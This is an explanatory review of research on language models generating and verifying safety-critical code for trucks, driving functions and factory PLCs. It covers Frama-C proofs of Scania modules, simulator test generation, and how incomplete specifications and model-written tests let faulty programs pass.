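In every row, the *proof goals* (the conditions the tool tries to prove) come from the formal specification, even where the model was not given it. The one fully verified program came from a model that was given only English text and the list of variables.

None of the six programs that the two models wrote from the high-level text passed, for any module. Patil and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of high-level requirements and their lack of technical detail. The lack of detail was probably the larger problem, since no reader could have extracted 17 low-level requirements from one sentence.

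The percentages in the second column are hard to compare because the tool derives its goals from the code as well as from the contract, so each program has different goals. The number of goals ranges from 26 to 52 and does not follow the length of the program. A program of 30 lines had 52 goals, while one of 65 lines had 40. The goals also differ in importance, and the one that failed in the low-level row could concern a side issue or the lamp itself. It could even be true, because the automatic solvers sometimes fail to prove true statements. The safest comparison is whether the solvers proved all of a program's goals. By that measure, the first program, with 13 of 26 goals proved, and the next, with 39 of 40, both fail.

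Each row also reflects only one program. The researchers had the models choose words with a fair amount of randomness, so a second run could have reversed the order of the rows. For instance, GPT-4-turbo went from 30 of 30 to 40 of 52 when the researchers added formal clauses to the text, but a single program for each version doesn't show that the clauses made it worse.

Over all 42 attempts, 35 programs compiled and 12 proved all their goals. Ten of the 12 were for the steering backup, and the other two modules had one each. (The paper's conclusion counts full proofs for only two of the three modules, but its results contain at least one for each.)

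### Programs that passed the same proof and behaved differently

In case the specification was incomplete, the researchers also compared the generated programs with Scania's own. They used DiffKemp, a tool meant to show that two programs behave identically. It transforms both programs without changing their behaviour and checks whether the results match. If it finds no match, either the programs behave differently or their structure is too different for the tool to match.

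DiffKemp found no match between Scania's code and any generated program, including the fully verified ones. The researchers inspected the programs and found two main reasons. One is that Scania's programs do things the specification never mentions. A model given only the specification could not reproduce this behavior, and leaving it out did not cause verification to fail.

The other reason is that the researchers turned ACSL's *ghost variables* into ordinary variables. Ghost variables exist only for the proof and cannot affect the program, but models tended to misuse them. After the change, the generated programs wrote to variables that Scania's programs did not have. That alone would have prevented a match, so we cannot tell from the failures how much the programs differed in ways that a driver would notice.

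Comparing the generated programs with each other avoids this problem. GPT-4-turbo wrote five steering-backup programs that passed the proof, each from a different combination of requirements. DiffKemp sorted them into three groups, with identical behaviour inside each group. Patil and colleagues concluded that the specification allowed several interpretations. DiffKemp can miss a match, so the five programs have at most three different behaviours and possibly fewer, but the conclusion is plausible. For example, a specification might require the backup to start when the main system fails but leave open whether it stops when the main system recovers.

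All three groups of programs might be acceptable despite behaving differently, like the two compliant brake-light programs in the red-light example. But an engineer who received only one of the five programs, with its proof, would not have learned that there was a choice of behaviour.

### Sending failed programs back

*VeCoGen* (Sevenhuijsen, Etemadi and Nyberg, 2024) describes a tool that adds the feedback spec2code's trial had left out. The tool asks a language model for ten programs, compiles each one and runs Frama-C on it, and stops if any program passes. Otherwise, it picks one of the programs that pass the most unit tests and returns it to the model with the error messages from the compiler or verifier. The model writes ten new versions, and the cycle repeats up to ten times.

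The tests used 15 small problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, instead of truck code. The researchers excluded problems whose solutions need loops, partly because loops make proofs harder to automate and car-industry standards restrict them. They also chose only problems whose formal specifications an expert could write within three hours each. GPT-3.5-turbo solved nine problems on the first attempt and four more after repairs, three of them in a single round.

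Most of the gain came from having many attempts and a reliable way to recognise a good one, rather than from the error messages. When the researchers asked the same model for 100 programs per problem and gave no feedback, it solved 12 of the 15 problems, although repairing programs was faster. The choice of model also mattered, as GPT-4o solved 14 problems and Llama-3.1-70B solved all 15.

The researchers also varied what the model received, as in the truck experiment. English descriptions led to 13 solved problems, with or without ACSL, while ACSL alone led to only eight. This comparison may somewhat overstate the advantage of English, because the problem descriptions were public and may have been in the models' training data, while the formal specifications were new. Still, both experiments suggest that the formal specification is more useful for checking a program than for telling a model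 what to write.

Feedback from a verifier moves a program towards the specification, even if the specification doesn't match what was intended. If the contract had contained only the single brake-light clause, the cycle would have accepted a program that never turns the lamp off. Sevenhuijsen and colleagues knew this risk and took two precautions. They confirmed that a known correct solution met each specification, which shows that the specification isn't too strict to allow that solution, and they had a second expert check that nothing was missing.

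Even experts make mistakes in specifications, though. To explain the notation, the paper uses a function that adds two numbers. The ACSL contract covers inputs from 0 to 1,000, but the English description gives the range as 1 to a million. A program that returned zero for anything above 1,000 would pass the proof and be wrong for nearly the whole range in the English description. The function is not one of the 15 test problems, but it is about as simple as a specification can be.

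### Why one module was so much easier

The Scania group returned to truck code on a larger scale in *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification* (Sevenhuijsen, Patil and colleagues, 2025). They tested ten models and four prompt styles on three production modules, with 800 programs for each module. For one module, 540 programs passed the functional proof, compared with 59 and 46 for the other two.

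These proportions look very much like those of 2024:

| | Steering backup | Steering fluid | Brake lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of C in Scania's version | 150 | 200 | 400 |
| Low-level requirements | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| Formal clauses | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Fully verified programs in 2024 | 10 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

The shares in the last row are 71%, 7% and 7%, close to the 68%, 7% and 6% of 2025. So the later experiment probably used the same three modules, and the 540 successes probably belong to the steering backup. If so, the one fully verified brake-light program of 2024 looks like luck, because at a success rate of about 7%, 14 attempts would produce one success on average, whatever the combination of requirements.

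A program has to get every requirement right at once, but the steering backup's having the fewest requirements can explain only part of its higher success rate. If a model had the same, independent chance of getting each formal clause right, a success rate of 68% with five clauses would imply a chance of 92% per clause. Success rates would then be about 46% with ten clauses and 26% with 17, far above the 6% or 7% that the models achieved. The clauses of the two harder modules must also be harder individually, or harder to combine.

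The steering-fluid module shows one likely reason. It warns the driver only after the fluid level has been low for a set time, because sloshing can cause a single low reading. The program therefore has to carry a timer from one 10-millisecond run to the next. Its correct behavior depends on earlier readings, which makes it harder to program and to prove correct.

Sevenhuijsen and colleagues report that many of the programs broke no other rules. The most common violations were reading or writing a shared value more than once per run, or making a variable visible to more of the program than necessary.

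### Conventions that experienced programmers know

A program can contain violations of this kind and still be proved functionally correct. For example, a contract might require the right warning at the right time, and a program might give that warning while also calling a function that belongs to another part of the truck. The proof still succeeds if the call does not affect anything the contract covers.

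*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 rules about how Scania's modules may interact. For example, a module may only call functions on an approved list, and must not read a variable before it is set. The researchers remark that experienced engineers may not need such rules in writing, but that written rules are needed for code from subcontractors, junior engineers or language models. The rules express intent that nobody had to specify when experienced engineers wrote the code. A new tool, VerNFR, checks most of the rules, but not yet whether a program calls functions in the right order.

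They then ran four checks on programs written by Scania's programmers and by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o. The programs were for two modules, the steering-fluid warning again and one that blocks two valves in an electric truck's gearbox when the motor might spin too fast. The checks were a compiler, Frama-C's functional proof, a test against the MISRA coding standard, and VerNFR, and every program compiled.

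| Module and programmer | Functional proof | MISRA | VerNFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox, Scania | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Gearbox, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Gearbox, GPT-4o | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Steering fluid, Scania | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Steering fluid, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Timed out | Failed | Passed |
| Steering fluid, GPT-4o | Timed out | Failed | Passed |

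For the gearbox, Claude's program did better than the code from Scania's own engineers, but the test applied the original MISRA rules, and Scania works with its own adaptation of them. For the steering fluid, the complaints about Scania's version concerned only files that the module includes. Claude also passed when the researchers withheld the list of approved functions. They suspect that the function names in the other files gave enough of a hint.

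The steering-fluid programs did not pass the functional proof within ten minutes, while the proof of Scania's version took about eight seconds. A timeout does not show that a program is wrong. Claude's versions may simply have been harder to prove, since they ran to around 180 lines against Scania's 88, but an engineer who needs a proof would still not have one. GPT-4-turbo produced a fully proved version of this module in 2024, but that result is little help in judging progress since then because the earlier experiment replaced the truck's shared database with plain variables.

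The gearbox module computes its output from scratch in each run, and the steering-fluid module needs its timer, so the pattern fits the explanation above. Amilon and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and report only a representative selection. Newer models may well cope with the timer, but they would still face the researchers' own problem of working out what this module was supposed to do.

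### Whether the specification costs more than the code

At the end of the first experiment, Patil and colleagues asked whether completing a specification would take more effort than the model saves. The model works only from the specification, so the specification has to be complete, which they judged to be rare in industry.

The best figures come from the 2026 study, in which a verification engineer took about two weeks to write the specifications for one module and make sure that Scania's existing program met them. The rules about approved functions took roughly one day, and the functional specification took the rest. The steering-fluid program has 88 lines, and its specification has 271: 127 for the module's own functions, 109 for the functions it calls and 35 for the interface. The contest problems in the VeCoGen study have a similar ratio, with a median of 25 lines of specification for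 nine lines of program.

Line counts are a crude measure, and the 109 lines about other functions could also be reused for other modules. Nobody seems to have published how long Scania's programmers needed for the 88 lines, but writing them probably took less than two weeks because the programmers already knew what the module was for.

The answer depends on what the firm would have done otherwise. Let *s* be the effort of writing the formal specification, *c* the effort of programming by hand, and *t* the effort of any testing and review that a proof makes unnecessary. For a firm that would not otherwise have written a formal specification, the new method pays if

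s < c + t

Writing the specification (*s*) takes two weeks and writing the code by hand (*c*) perhaps a few days, so the method saves time only if the proof replaces a good deal of testing. It might for brake lights or steering, although someone still has to try the finished truck. A firm that would have written the specification anyway, to prove its human programmers' code correct, saves *c* with no extra work. Reusing the specification for several versions of a program also saves time, as long as the requirements stay the same.

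Programming probably does not take most of the effort for small modules like these, so having a model do all of it saves little work. Amilon and colleagues describe functional specification and verification as the bottleneck, which is consistent with this.

Two weeks may even be too low an estimate for a new module. The researchers struggled with the steering-fluid requirements, which they considered poor. The documents also relied on Scania's conventions without explaining them, such as how to interpret the status that accompanies each value in the shared database. The researchers sensibly checked the existing program where the text was ambiguous or incomplete, so part of the specification came from the code. If the code contained a mistake at one of those points, the specification may now require the same mistake. For a new module, there would be no code to check, and the engineers would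 have to ask people instead. That could be slower, or possibly quicker if the right person worked nearby.

Even after the two weeks, the specification may be incomplete. Scania's program met it, so it permits what that program does, but it may also permit behaviour that nobody wants. Generated programs could help find such gaps because they are easy to produce. An engineer could ask for several, keep those that pass the proof and look for differences in behaviour, as DiffKemp did with the steering backup. The engineer could then ask someone who knows the intent about each difference. Agreement between the programs would be weaker evidence, because models often misread requirements in the same way.

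The obvious way to reduce *s* is to have a model write the formal specification as well, but it has few examples to learn from. When Hertzberg, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues assembled *CASP* (2025), a collection of verified C programs with their formal specifications, they knew of no other that would allow systematic testing. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) attempts this approach with VeriGen-C, a system in which a model turns an English requirement into both a C program and its ACSL contract. The system steers the model towards contracts that Frama-C can handle and repairs the pairs that fail.

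Having a model write both the contract and the program removes much of the labour, but also some of the protection. When a person writes the contract and a model writes the program, a misreading by one of them will often make the proof fail. If the same model misreads the requirement the same way both times, the contract and the program agree, and the proof succeeds. VeriGen-C therefore checks each proven pair against the original requirement before accepting it. This can catch a contract that differs from the English text, but it can't determine whether a truck with a low supply voltage should light its brake lights if the text doesn't specify that.

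## Driving functions and their tests generated from regulations and descriptions

Proofs like Scania's need a formal specification, which most vehicle functions do not have. Engineers test these functions instead, usually in a simulator first, and for some functions a regulation prescribes the tests. For automatic emergency braking in cars and light vans, UN Regulation 152 prescribes test drives towards a stationary car, a moving car and a pedestrian.

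In *Are requirements really all you need?*, Lebioda, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) at the Technical University of Munich used GPT-4o to turn such descriptions into configurations for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The braking software was fixed, and GPT-4o configured the car's sensors, the starting situation of each test, and the checks on the outcome.

### From a sentence to a distance

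The researchers sorted the requirements by what it takes to turn them into settings.

- A *direct* requirement matches one setting. A horizontal field of view of 120 degrees becomes `horizontal_fov: 120`.
- An *indirect* requirement needs a conversion that general knowledge is enough for. If a camera takes 10 frames per second, the simulator needs the time between frames, which is 0.1 seconds.
- An *abstract* requirement needs information from somewhere else. A camera may have to sit 1 m from the front of the car, but the simulator measures from the car's middle. In a car 5.5 m long, the front is 2.75 m from the middle, so the camera goes at 2.75 − 1 = 1.75 m.

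The starting distance between two cars is also abstract. In one test, a car approaches a stationary one at 20 km/h. The requirements give no distance in metres. Instead, the main part of the test has to start at a *time to collision* of at least four seconds, after at least two seconds of driving straight ahead. Time to collision is how long the cars would take to touch if neither changed speed:

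time to collision = distance / closing speed

The closing speed here is 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s, so the distances are:

main part: 4 s × 5.56 m/s = 22.2 m

approach: 2 s × 5.56 m/s = 11.1 m

total: 33.3 m

GPT-4o often left out the 11.1 m. It also often left out the room that a car needs to get up to 20 km/h, which the requirements only imply. The sample program in the study places the cars 33.3 m apart, with no such room. If the simulated car starts from rest and accelerates at 2 m/s², it needs 7.7 m to reach 20 km/h. That leaves 0.6 seconds of steady approach instead of two. (If the simulator starts the car at full speed, the program is right.)

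The pedestrian test is harder because the car and the pedestrian must reach the same point at the same time. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers 5.6 m in four seconds, so the pedestrian must be 5.6 m from the middle of the car's path when the car is 22.2 m away. The program has to find a suitable road, place both on it and start the pedestrian at the right moment.

### Nearly right and fully right

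Lebioda and colleagues ran each prompt 50 times for the sensors and 20 times for the other tasks. They checked every configuration with assertions, which are automatic tests of single settings.

| Task | Prompt | Average share of assertions passed | Fully correct on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors (33 requirements) | Instructions only | 0.81 | 0% |
| Sensors | With an example | 0.86 | 0% |
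| Sensors | With an example and worked reasoning | 0.99 | 80% |
| Sensors, requirements shuffled | With an example and worked reasoning | 0.89 | 10% |
| Car-to-car test | Instructions only | 0.78 | 0% |
| Car-to-car test | With a worked example | 0.95 | 65% |
| Pedestrian test | Instructions only | 0.59 | 0% |
| Pedestrian test | With a worked example | 0.70 | 0% |
| Checks on the outcome | Instructions only | 0.84 | 45% |
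| Checks on the outcome | With an example | 0.98 | 90% |
| Checks on the outcome | With an example and worked reasoning | 1.00 | 100% |

With one example in the prompt, the model met 86% of the assertions about the sensors on average, but none of the 50 configurations was fully correct. A nearly correct configuration can still give a misleading test result, because an emergency brake tested with a camera in the wrong place may behave differently than it would in the real vehicle.

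The jump from 0% to 80% somewhat overstates the benefit of the worked reasoning. That reasoning covered the two requirements that the model had failed most often, so the researchers already knew where it went wrong and had shown it the solution. A firm with new requirements would first have to find where the model fails.

Shuffling the order of the requirements cut the share of fully correct first attempts from 80% to 10%. In 20 attempts with shuffled requirements, the chance of at least one correct configuration was still 93%, but a correct configuration only helps someone who can recognise it, as the researchers could with their assertions.

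Current models would probably place the cameras better than GPT-4o, which is long out of date. These models would still have to infer the run-up, because no requirement mentions it.

### A check that can hardly fail

The checks on the outcome were the most reliable part, but a printed example shows how a wrong one can go unnoticed. The requirement is that the car travels at 20 km/h when it brakes. The generated check instead confirms that the speed is 20 km/h at an event called `reached_target_speed`, when it can hardly be anything else. If the car then sped up to 25 km/h before braking, the check would still pass. It should have used the event that marks the start of braking, which another check in the same file uses. The researchers present the file without objection, so it presumably passed their own assertions.

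Here the model misread a requirement about the test, while people supplied the braking function. The danger is greater when a model also writes the function, because the same misreading can enter both the function and its test, as it can with a program and its contract. The wrong function then passes. Passing a test also gives weaker assurance than a proof.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much protection is lost when models write tests after the code. They collected faulty Python programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and had the models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code existed. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference. Detection probably fell because faulty code in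 the prompt makes a model more likely to write tests that agree with it.

The researchers deliberately kept faults that were hard to detect, and the tasks had nothing to do with vehicles, so a carmaker should not expect the same percentages. The comparison between writing tests before and after the code matters more. Writing them first helped a good deal, but those tests still missed three quarters of the faults. Some faults may have been missed because the tests and the code were based on the same misreading of the task, which changing the order cannot prevent.

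Other experiments had similar results. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models wrote tests from faulty code, and only 2.98% of those tests failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a faulty function that compares two pieces of text. The function returned the wrong answer in one case, and the model wrote a test that required that answer.

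### An emergency brake that took every obstacle to be parked

A driving function from the same Munich group contained a misreading that its test could not expose. In *Automating Automotive Software Development*, Pan, Song and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o six requirements for an emergency brake. The function had to calculate the time to collision from the distance and relative speed, then brake partially when that time fell below two seconds and fully when it fell below one.

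According to the first requirement, the system would receive distance and relative speed from the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The existing software component, however, supplied only distances. GPT-4o therefore used the car's own speed as the relative speed, which is correct only if the obstacle is stationary.

The only system test was a drive towards a car stopped at a red light. Both ways of calculating relative speed give the same answer when the car ahead is stationary, so the vehicle under test braked in time and passed. The researchers still noticed the mistake and added a requirement to calculate relative speed from two distance measurements and the time between them. The model then wrote a version that did so.

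The original version would have braked unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. Suppose that two cars drive 13 m apart, both at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). The gap is not closing, so there is no collision to avoid. The function would still calculate 13 / 13.9 = 0.94 seconds and brake fully, which could be dangerous with other traffic behind.

People chose the test in this case. A model that wrote tests under the same assumption would have had no basis for choosing a different one.

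Tests taken from Regulation 152 might not have exposed the fault either, even though the car ahead is moving in some of them. Suppose the test car approaches at 60 km/h and the car ahead is moving at 20 km/h. The closing speed is 11.1 m/s, but the faulty function uses 16.7 m/s, so it starts partial braking at 33 m instead of 22 m and avoids the collision more easily than a correct function would. To expose this fault, a test has to include a situation in which the car should not brake.

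### Cruise control at ten metres

In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had a language model write code for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a suitable distance from the one ahead. They chose Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which is small enough to run on a firm's own computers, because carmakers are reluctant to send their data elsewhere.

Each version of the code had to pass a structure check, compilation, static analysis with MISRA rules, and unit tests. After a failure, the model generated a new version. It received no details of failed unit tests, so that it could not simply fit the code to them. Over three runs, it needed an average of 16.3 iterations, eight of them for the unit tests.

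The three resulting functions then followed a simulated car whose behaviour varied at random. All kept a gap of about 10 m, mostly between 8 and 12 m, and none braked harder than 5 m/s². They met both criteria, but the criteria leave much unspecified.

One open matter is how the gap should change with speed. The researchers took a minimum gap from ISO 15622, the standard for adaptive cruise control:

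max(c_min, τ_min · v)

Here *c_min* is a fixed distance, *τ_min* is a minimum time gap and *v* is the car's speed. Above a certain speed the second term is larger, so the required gap grows with speed. Kirchner and Knoll then added a nominal following distance of 10 m, as a balance between safety and comfort, without limiting it to a range of speeds. If *τ_min* were one second, the two requirements would contradict each other above 36 km/h.

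| Speed | Time gap at 10 m | Distance needed for a one-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.2 s | 8 m |
| 50 km/h | 0.72 s | 14 m |
| 90 km/h | 0.40 s | 25 m |
| 130 km/h | 0.28 s | 36 m |

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, assumes that a skilled driver takes 0.75 seconds to react when the car ahead brakes. A car following at 10 m covers that distance in less than 0.75 seconds at any speed above 48 km/h. Kirchner and Knoll plot distance and acceleration but not speed, so their simulated cars may have been slow enough for 10 m to be a sensible gap. In that case, the functions may be fine in town, but we can infer little from their test results about motorways, where drivers are more likely to use cruise control.

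The braking limit leaves a different matter open. It was meant to apply only when the car was not making an emergency stop, yet the study counts it as a success that braking stayed below 5 m/s² even in emergencies. That may be the opposite of what a driver wants. Suppose that both cars are travelling at speed *v*, 10 m apart. The first brakes at 8 m/s² and the second immediately brakes at 5 m/s². They stop without touching only if

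v²/(2 × 5) − v²/(2 × 8) ≤ 10

which means that *v* can be at most 16.3 m/s, or 59 km/h. Any delay lowers that speed. The Munich group's requirements from Regulation 152 include a braking demand of *at least* 5 m/s², so the upper limit for this cruise control is the lower limit for an emergency brake. A separate emergency brake could take over, of course, but neither criterion requires the car to have one.

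The accelerations also fluctuated throughout the drive. Kirchner and Knoll call this typical, and it may be, but a car that kept switching between speeding up and slowing down would meet both criteria even though its passengers would find it annoying.

### Tests that people wrote at Volvo

In *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025), from Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology, had models write two driving functions but left the tests to people. The functions were adaptive cruise control and an evasive manoeuvre in which the car changes lanes because braking can no longer prevent a collision.

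The evasive manoeuvre had to handle seven simulated situations. In three, another car cuts in and brakes with a time gap of only 0.4 seconds, the gap the Munich cruise control would keep at 90 km/h. Two more add a vehicle that blocks the escape lane. In the last two, nothing is in the way and the car has to stay in its lane. A function that reacts when it shouldn't will fail these last two tests, and the Munich emergency brake had no tests of this kind.

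After each simulation, a script turned the recorded data into sentences, such as a statement that the car had collided with another at 13.3 seconds. The model then had one chance to correct its program. For cruise control, GPT-4 succeeded in 6 of 20 first attempts and in 5 of 14 corrections. For the evasive manoeuvre, it produced one successful program on the first attempt and one by correction. Six of the corrected evasive programs were worse than the originals because they did not run or crashed in some situations, so the system kept whichever version had done better.

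The correction prompt described the test situations, so a model could have improved its score by fitting its program to those seven situations. The group withheld the descriptions for this reason in *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025). That study reports the same numbers of successful first attempts for GPT-4, apparently from the same runs, but examines more closely why programs failed.

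Some of GPT-4's programs changed lanes too late because they used the wrong threshold for a safe distance or for the time to collision. The requirement was to avoid an "imminent collision", with no definition of "imminent". The researchers left the numbers out on purpose to avoid steering the models towards one solution, and pointed out that such values have to come from tuning, standards, regulations or the company's experts. These failures are therefore partly failures of the requirement, because the tests relied on a judgement about what is too late that the model was never given. If the model had also written the tests, it might well have used its own threshold in both the program and the tests.

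The simplest requirement in the study was that the car should start braking if its speed "exceeds 10 m/s2", although m/s2 is a unit of acceleration. All 20 of GPT-4's programs passed, so they presumably compared the speed with 10 m/s. The paper repeats the unit when it discusses the results, so the researchers seem to have missed the mistake. Silently correcting the unit in the code is convenient when the correction is right, but it leaves the mistake in the requirement for the next reader.

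Nouri, Andersson and colleagues also showed their system to eleven experts at two carmakers. Seven called it very useful and four useful. One expert warned that a model does not see the larger system in which a function will work and may drift from the intended goal. One proposal was to update the requirements as well as the code after each failed simulation. Pan and colleagues did essentially this when they repaired the emergency brake. The advantage is that the next program is generated from better requirements.

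### What the 2026 systems do differently

The Munich group now has a model read Regulation 152 itself, whereas in the configuration study people extracted the requirements by hand. *Think Inside the Chunk* (Zolfaghari, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) describes RegulaRAG, a system that finds the relevant clauses, follows their references to other clauses and tables, and passes all this text to a language model, which writes the test descriptions. The group compared the output with 59 descriptions it compiled by hand. RegulaRAG scored 83 out of 100 and the next best method scored 58, on a measure that rewards accuracy and subtracts points for uneven results across the kinds of test.

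The typical errors are easy to overlook. The models usually got the wording right but inserted wrong numbers or confused the limits for loaded and empty cars. Such a description could score about 95% on an ordinary measure of text similarity, so the researchers had to add a penalty for wrong numbers. If a model copies a permitted impact speed that is too high from the wrong column, a car that brakes too weakly will pass. Even the improved scoring is slightly lenient because it treats numbers within 5% of each other as equal. A test at 62 km/h would count as matching one at 60 km/h, although the regulation allows the speed to be up to 2 km/h lower but not higher.

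Engineers can now also inspect a model of the behaviour that sits between the requirement and the code. An early version appears in Petrovic, Kroth and colleagues (2025), *LLM-Empowered Event-Chain Driven Code Generation for ADAS in SDV systems*, a project with CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company. A language model was given one sentence and had to write code that turns on a car's hazard lights when a camera or lidar detects a pedestrian. It first produced an *event chain*, a diagram of what happens in which order. A program then checked that detection came before the lights and that the reaction took no more than 90 milliseconds. The code worked on a test bench with a modified VW ID. Buzz.

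No rule covered when the lights should go off again. A brake-light clause that says only when the lights come on would leave the same gap. The sentence also mentions only "camera", but the system had separate messages for a front and a back camera, so somebody has to decide whether a pedestrian behind the car counts.

*LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari et al., 2026) applies the same idea to finished code. A model turns the code into an event chain, and a program checks the chain against rules about the order of events. The paper tests this on three faulty emergency-braking programs: one accelerated when it detected a pedestrian, one relied on a lidar that the car did not have, and one braked before detecting anybody. *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (Petrovic and Knoll, 2026) reports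 that GPT-5 had a success rate of up to 100% in finding and correcting such faults, and that two models that run on a firm's own computers reached 80% to 90%.

Rules about order are suited to catching crude faults like these. The emergency brake that assumed every obstacle was parked would probably have passed, because it detected the obstacle, calculated a time, decided and braked in the right order. A language model also draws the event chain and may write the rules, so a misreading can still affect both. An engineer who looks at the diagram might catch it if the diagram shows how the function calculates relative speed.

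Petrovic and Knoll also report that the group demonstrated an emergency brake based on Regulation 152 on a vehicle test bench, and that their methods speed up development at least tenfold. For the pedestrian tests in the simulator, however, they still give the 2025 result, in which no configuration was fully correct. RegulaRAG can now decline to answer when the text it finds doesn't support an answer, a smaller change that may be more useful for unclear requirements.

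*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon Web Services and the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, describes an assistant with separate tools for generating, editing and verifying code, so that developers can start a check themselves instead of relying on the model to check its own work. In a two-week trial on production projects, developers reported using the verification tool the most, including on code they had written themselves.

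## Control programs for factories and process plants

Many machines in factories and process plants run on a programmable logic controller (PLC). The PLC repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program from top to bottom, and only then updates its outputs. One pass through this cycle is called a *scan*. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) gives 100 to 1,000 ms as a typical interval between scans. Variables keep their values from one scan to the next, so an output can depend on something that happened hours earlier. If a program sets the same output twice in one scan, the machine receives only the later value.

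The standard IEC 61131-3 defines the usual PLC languages. The slicer's program was in *Structured Text*, which resembles the older language Pascal. In a *function block diagram*, engineers instead draw boxes and connect the outputs of one to the inputs of another. Each box is a *function block*, a piece of program with its own memory, such as a timer. (Other languages include ladder diagrams, which look like electrical circuits, and sequential function charts, which show the steps of a process.)

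### Start the pump when the level is high

In this invented example, a pump drains rainwater from a pit at a factory. The only requirement is "Start the pump when the level is high." The PLC has three inputs: `high` is true while water covers an upper sensor, `empty` is true while the water is below a lower sensor, and `stop` is true while somebody holds down a stop button. One programmer writes a program called Follow:

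`pump := high AND NOT stop;`

Another writes Latch, which keeps the pump running until something stops it:

```
IF empty OR stop THEN pump := FALSE; END_IF;
IF high THEN pump := TRUE; END_IF;
```

Both compile. The table skips the many scans in which nothing changes, and the water never falls below the lower sensor.

| Scan | What happens | `high` | `stop` | Follow | Latch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
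| 1 | The pit is filling | false | false | off | off |
| 2 | Water reaches the upper sensor | true | false | on | on |
| 3 | The level drops just below the sensor | false | false | **off** | **on** |
| 4 | A ripple covers the sensor again | true | false | on | on |
| 5 | Somebody presses the stop button | true | true | **off** | **on** |
| 6 | They let go, and the level drops | false | false | **off** | **on** |
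| 7 | The power returns after a cut | false | false | off | off, or on if `pump` kept its value |

Follow holds the water close to the upper sensor and may switch the motor on and off every few seconds, which wears it out. Latch would empty the pit, which is easier on the motor but would be a mistake if the factory also relied on the pit for firefighting water.

In scan 5 the stop button has no effect on Latch. The line with `stop` sets `pump` to false, the line with `high` sets it back to true, and the motor receives only the final value. If the two lines were swapped, the button would stop the pump, but the pump would restart by itself as soon as the person released the button if the water was still high. The version in which the button has no effect even fits the literal requirement better, because the requirement makes no exception for a stop button.

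After a power cut, an ordinary PLC variable resets to its starting value, so Latch leaves the pit half full until the water rises again. If the programmer has set `pump` to keep its value through a power cut, the motor starts as soon as the power returns, possibly while an electrician is working on it.

Neither program waits before starting the pump. A five-second delay would stop ripples from starting it. But if ripples uncovered the sensor every four seconds, the timer would keep restarting and the pit could overflow with the pump off.

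### From plant descriptions to diagrams

Early systems for generating PLC code worked on small programming tasks. In 2024, LLM4PLC fed compiler and verifier errors back to the model and raised the success rate on a manufacturing testbed from 47% to 72%. Agents4PLC then divided the work among several cooperating agents. Kersting and Benndorf (2026) report in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* that Agents4PLC with GPT-4o produced verifiable code for 68% of easy tasks and 42% of medium ones.

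Spec2Control, which Koziolek and colleagues developed at ABB, a maker of control systems, starts from the kind of document that plant engineers actually receive. A contractor describes how a plant should behave in a *control narrative*, a prose text of anything from 5 to more than 500 pages. Control engineers turn it into function block diagrams or other PLC code, which can take a team of ten more than a year for a mid-sized plant. Spec2Control has seven steps:

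1. An engineer chooses how to divide the narrative, often by its own sections.
2. The software extracts the text of one section.
3. A language model picks the library blocks that the section needs and a *control strategy*, which is a standard arrangement of blocks, for example to keep two flows in a fixed ratio.
4. The model writes the diagram as text, in stages: blocks, connections, settings, interlocks (by which the state of one device stops another) and alarms. A further model call checks that nothing is missing.
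5. Conventional software converts the text into a diagram and lays it out.
6. The engineer opens the diagram in a normal programming tool, corrects it and tests it.
7. The engineer loads the finished program onto the controller.

One section describes a reactor in an ammonium nitrate plant, where acid may flow in only while the reactor is between 20% and 90% full. Koziolek and colleagues explain that a high or low alarm stops the inflow, which prevents overflow and underflow. It does prevent overflow, but closing the inlets cannot raise a low level, and a reactor that starts out empty would never fill. Presumably the operators bypass the rule at start-up, or something else fills the reactor first. A control engineer would probably ask. (Spec2Control does not yet handle start-up and shutdown sequences.)

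### Ten plants and 65 sections

Customers' narratives are confidential, so the researchers had a language model write ten new ones from textbook descriptions and plant drawings, and experienced engineers checked them. The plants are:

- an ammonium nitrate plant
- a benzene distillation column
- a coking refinery
- the seawater intake of a desalination plant
- a natural gas liquefaction plant
- a system for separating and storing oil and water
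- a pulp and paper mill
- a steelworks
- a chemical distillation system with several columns
- a wastewater plant

GPT-5 wrote diagrams for 65 sections in all, and the researchers compared them with reference diagrams that experts had reviewed.

| What the researchers compared | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Control strategy | 100% |
| Blocks for the strategy | 99.6% |
| Connections for the strategy | 98.6% |
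| Alarm settings | 97.1% (168 of 173) |

The model ran without human help. Afterwards, an engineer would have had to add a valve the model left out at the paper mill, correct a connection to a ratio controller, and remove a valve signal the model had fed back to another controller. In the five wrong alarm settings, the model had either invented a value or missed one in the text.

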